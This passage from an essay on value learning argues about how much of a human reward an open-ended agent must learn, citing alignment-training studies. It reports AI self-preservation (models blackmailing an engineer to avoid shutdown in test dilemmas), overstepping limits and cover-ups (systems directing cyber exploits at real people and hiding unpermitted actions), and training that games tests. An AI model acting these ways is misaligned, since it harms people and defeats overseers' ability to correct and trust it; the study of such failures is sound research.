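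The weak point is the list of features. A robot that represents foods only by sweetness and crunch will treat a peanut like any other crunchy food, even if the person is allergic, and more data on sweetness won't correct this. The bound that Villin and colleagues prove for unseen dynamics has a separate term for the corresponding error, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 1,000 also raises Amin and colleagues' limit on mistakes more than 10,000-fold.

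How many dimensions human values have is an empirical question, and the nearest measurements are of language models' behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on a large number of alignment tests, including tests of deception, factual accuracy and flattery. A single combined score accounted for 28 per cent of the variation between the results, compared with the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.11. The tests therefore have something in common, but the combined score leaves most of the variation unexplained. Also, a model's honesty and factual accuracy could rise together because of how developers train it, which would reveal little about how many separate things people care about.

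### If most unlisted tasks hardly matter

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to know the reward precisely for tasks that are rare or in which mistakes matter little. Suppose the pear comes within reach on one trip in a thousand, and choosing wrongly then means a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.001 per trip, which hardly justifies a question unless the robot makes a great many trips.

Leaving the reward unidentified works for one rare task but less well for all rare tasks together. If there are a thousand kinds of task, each arising about once in a thousand trips and each with equally serious consequences if the robot gets it wrong, the robot encounters one of them per trip on average. An agent with open-ended work may spend much of its time on tasks that are individually rare.

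The designer also needs some knowledge of the reward to tell which tasks are low-stakes. If a robot is set to assume that the reward for any food is between 0 and 2, it will calculate that a wrong choice loses at most 2, which is false for someone with an allergy. This doesn't defeat the reply, because rough limits on the reward are much easier to learn than exact values, but the limits have to be right in every situation the agent may encounter.

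Tasks and states also don't arrive at random. The recommendation system in the table above ended with no diversity because it was pushing towards that state. An agent's own choices determine where it ends up, so a designer may be far off if they estimate how often it will run into a situation from how often people do.

### If the agent can ask when the task arrives

The agent need not learn the value of pears today if it can ask when it first sees one. The assistance framework handles relevance this way, and this is probably the best reply to the objection. Although nobody can rule out in advance that pears will matter, the agent only has to keep the question of their value open. Christiano relies on the same point when he writes that AI systems can keep collecting data and querying users as the ways people interact with AI change.

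But the agent has to notice that the task is new. The robot whose map lacked a door computed a regret of zero, so it had no reason to ask. The agent also has to consult the person before taking a step it can't undo, and recognizing such steps again requires some idea of what she values. A robot that doesn't know she cares about an old fruit tree won't ask before cutting it down to reach the last pear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition on speed applies too, since a person who reviews requests once a week can't steer an agent that meets a new kind of decision every minute.

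The essay *What is narrow value learning?* points out that people haven't yet developed the criteria by which they would judge situations nobody has seen before, so sometimes the person has no answer to give. Christiano mentions population ethics and unforeseen technologies as examples, and suspects that in many such cases there is no unified notion of "what I want". If so, the feasible set is wide because there is no settled fact to learn, and the learner could not find one by learning the whole reward early or by asking about it late. An objection that requires the learner to recover the entire reward assumes that a complete reward exists.

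### If the agent keeps to a narrow remit

Christiano's essay offers a way to reject the premise about open-ended tasks by distinguishing two things people might mean by an AI system that learns what they want. In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, it learns the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new problems. Such a system does not try to replace her short-term plans with very different ones, though it may correct mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes.

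The narrow version fits the methods in the earlier sections well, because each small goal comes with its own limited set of choices. But "without inconveniencing anyone" and "without introducing new problems" are already open-ended. The more ways a system has to secure the appointment, the more it needs to know about what counts as an inconvenience. Christiano, however, sees the main difficulty as the fact that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans.

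He still thinks that narrow learning goes further than it first appears to. People have clear intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and staying in effective control of the AI systems they use. A system could pursue these goals ingeniously and leave the question of what the resources are for until later. It could also learn how a person deliberates and help her avoid errors, so that "valuable" might come to mean whatever she would judge valuable after long reflection. And if people can make sophisticated plans with assistants that serve only their short-term goals, nobody has to teach a machine their long-term ones.

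In each case, the system learns something that is useful whatever the rest of the reward turns out to be. A robot that doesn't know whether its owner prefers pears or apples can still earn money to buy either. But whether this benefits the owner depends on how the robot earns the money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any incomplete objective, including acquiring resources, so the system also needs to know what not to sacrifice for them.

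A designer can also limit what the agent is able to do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that human preferences are too complex to write down, and that a fixed objective about outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something of value. In the recommendation example, a system too weak to get past the middle row would only do good, but finding that row requires knowing the true utility. A cautious designer can stop well short of it and give up some benefit, though anyone who wants the new strategies Skalse has in mind is unlikely to accept that loss for long.

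### If a small core is enough

Perhaps the agent needs to get only a few things exactly right, the most important being its willingness to let people correct it. If it accepts correction, its errors about everything else are temporary. For example, if the robot brings corn but goes back for an apple when told to, its wrong belief about her tastes wastes one trip.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sets a target of this limited kind. He asks what it would take to give an advanced AI system motivations that would keep it from going rogue, including in situations where it could succeed. His first step is to get it to follow instructions in situations where failure would be safe. Christiano's example of remaining in effective control is similar, and so is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's requirement that the robot not hinder the person who updates its objective.

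This reply changes what counts as decision-relevant. The designer only has to ask which facts could alter whether people can still put things right afterwards, rather than which could alter the best choice in some task. That set is much smaller, but not obviously simple. Christiano acknowledges that the system would have to learn a robust version of a concept like "meaningful control". If an agent persuades its owner not to correct it, or acts so fast that her correction comes too late, is she still in control? More such cases arise as the agent takes on more tasks, so the core also has an open-ended domain.

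A core of this kind also doesn't make the agent good at its job. It limits how long errors last, but the person still has to notice each one, and some losses are permanent by the time she does. In tests by Jagadeesh and colleagues, recent language models were still relatively weak on some traits, including openness to correction, at least as of the GPT-5.5 generation.

### What language models suggest

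Language models are the nearest thing to agents with open-ended tasks, and their developers face the objection in practice. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that they can't list and train on every scenario in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, might misbehave. So they studied which kinds of training carry over to unlisted scenarios.

The researchers started with a set of tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different kinds of data, then measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over three of these tests.

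| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines the option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, so these data look least like the tests. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data on near copies of the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training directly on test-like cases improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because a developer loses a warning sign while much of the problem remains. They saw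 something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

Training on both documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs also generalised, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

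Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results on a larger scale when they replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three. Its scores were 9 percentage points higher on average across all 53. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code.

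Targeted training sometimes changes behaviour beyond its target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed fixes for ten measurable failures by repeatedly improving scores on public benchmarks. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on larger models. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

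One could read these results as evidence about how much of a reward one has to learn. Broad training that carries over would suggest that the reward has a few underlying dimensions or a small core, and narrow training that doesn't would suggest that the data fit too many possible rewards. Declining to blackmail an engineer fits "be honest and accept oversight", but it also fits "avoid this kind of trap", just as a left turn towards an apple fits both a liking for apples and a liking for left turns. On that reading, the examples with reasons worked better because they ruled out the shallower explanation.

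But Kutasov and colleagues and Lindsey measured behaviour, not whether the data identify a reward. Even when the data are enough to determine what people want, a model can behave badly in a new situation because training failed to instil it, or because the model represents it accurately but acts on something else. Good results are also ambiguous, since two models can both score zero on a blackmail test and still differ in a situation outside the tests. This is why Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action. Nor can anyone compute the regret, because there is no true reward to compare with.

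Measuring identification would require holding the data fixed and seeing how much the models that fit them can differ. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, so the alignment data were evidently compatible with both sets of values, and the earlier documents determined which set each model learned. This shows that an ambiguity existed, but not how many others did or which of them would matter in the tasks people give such models. A developer could look for more by training many models on the same data from different random starting points and comparing them on new tasks. Any disagreement would mean that the data had left something relevant undetermined. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the data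 had settled the matter, because networks with the same design can generalize in the same way even where the data don't support it.
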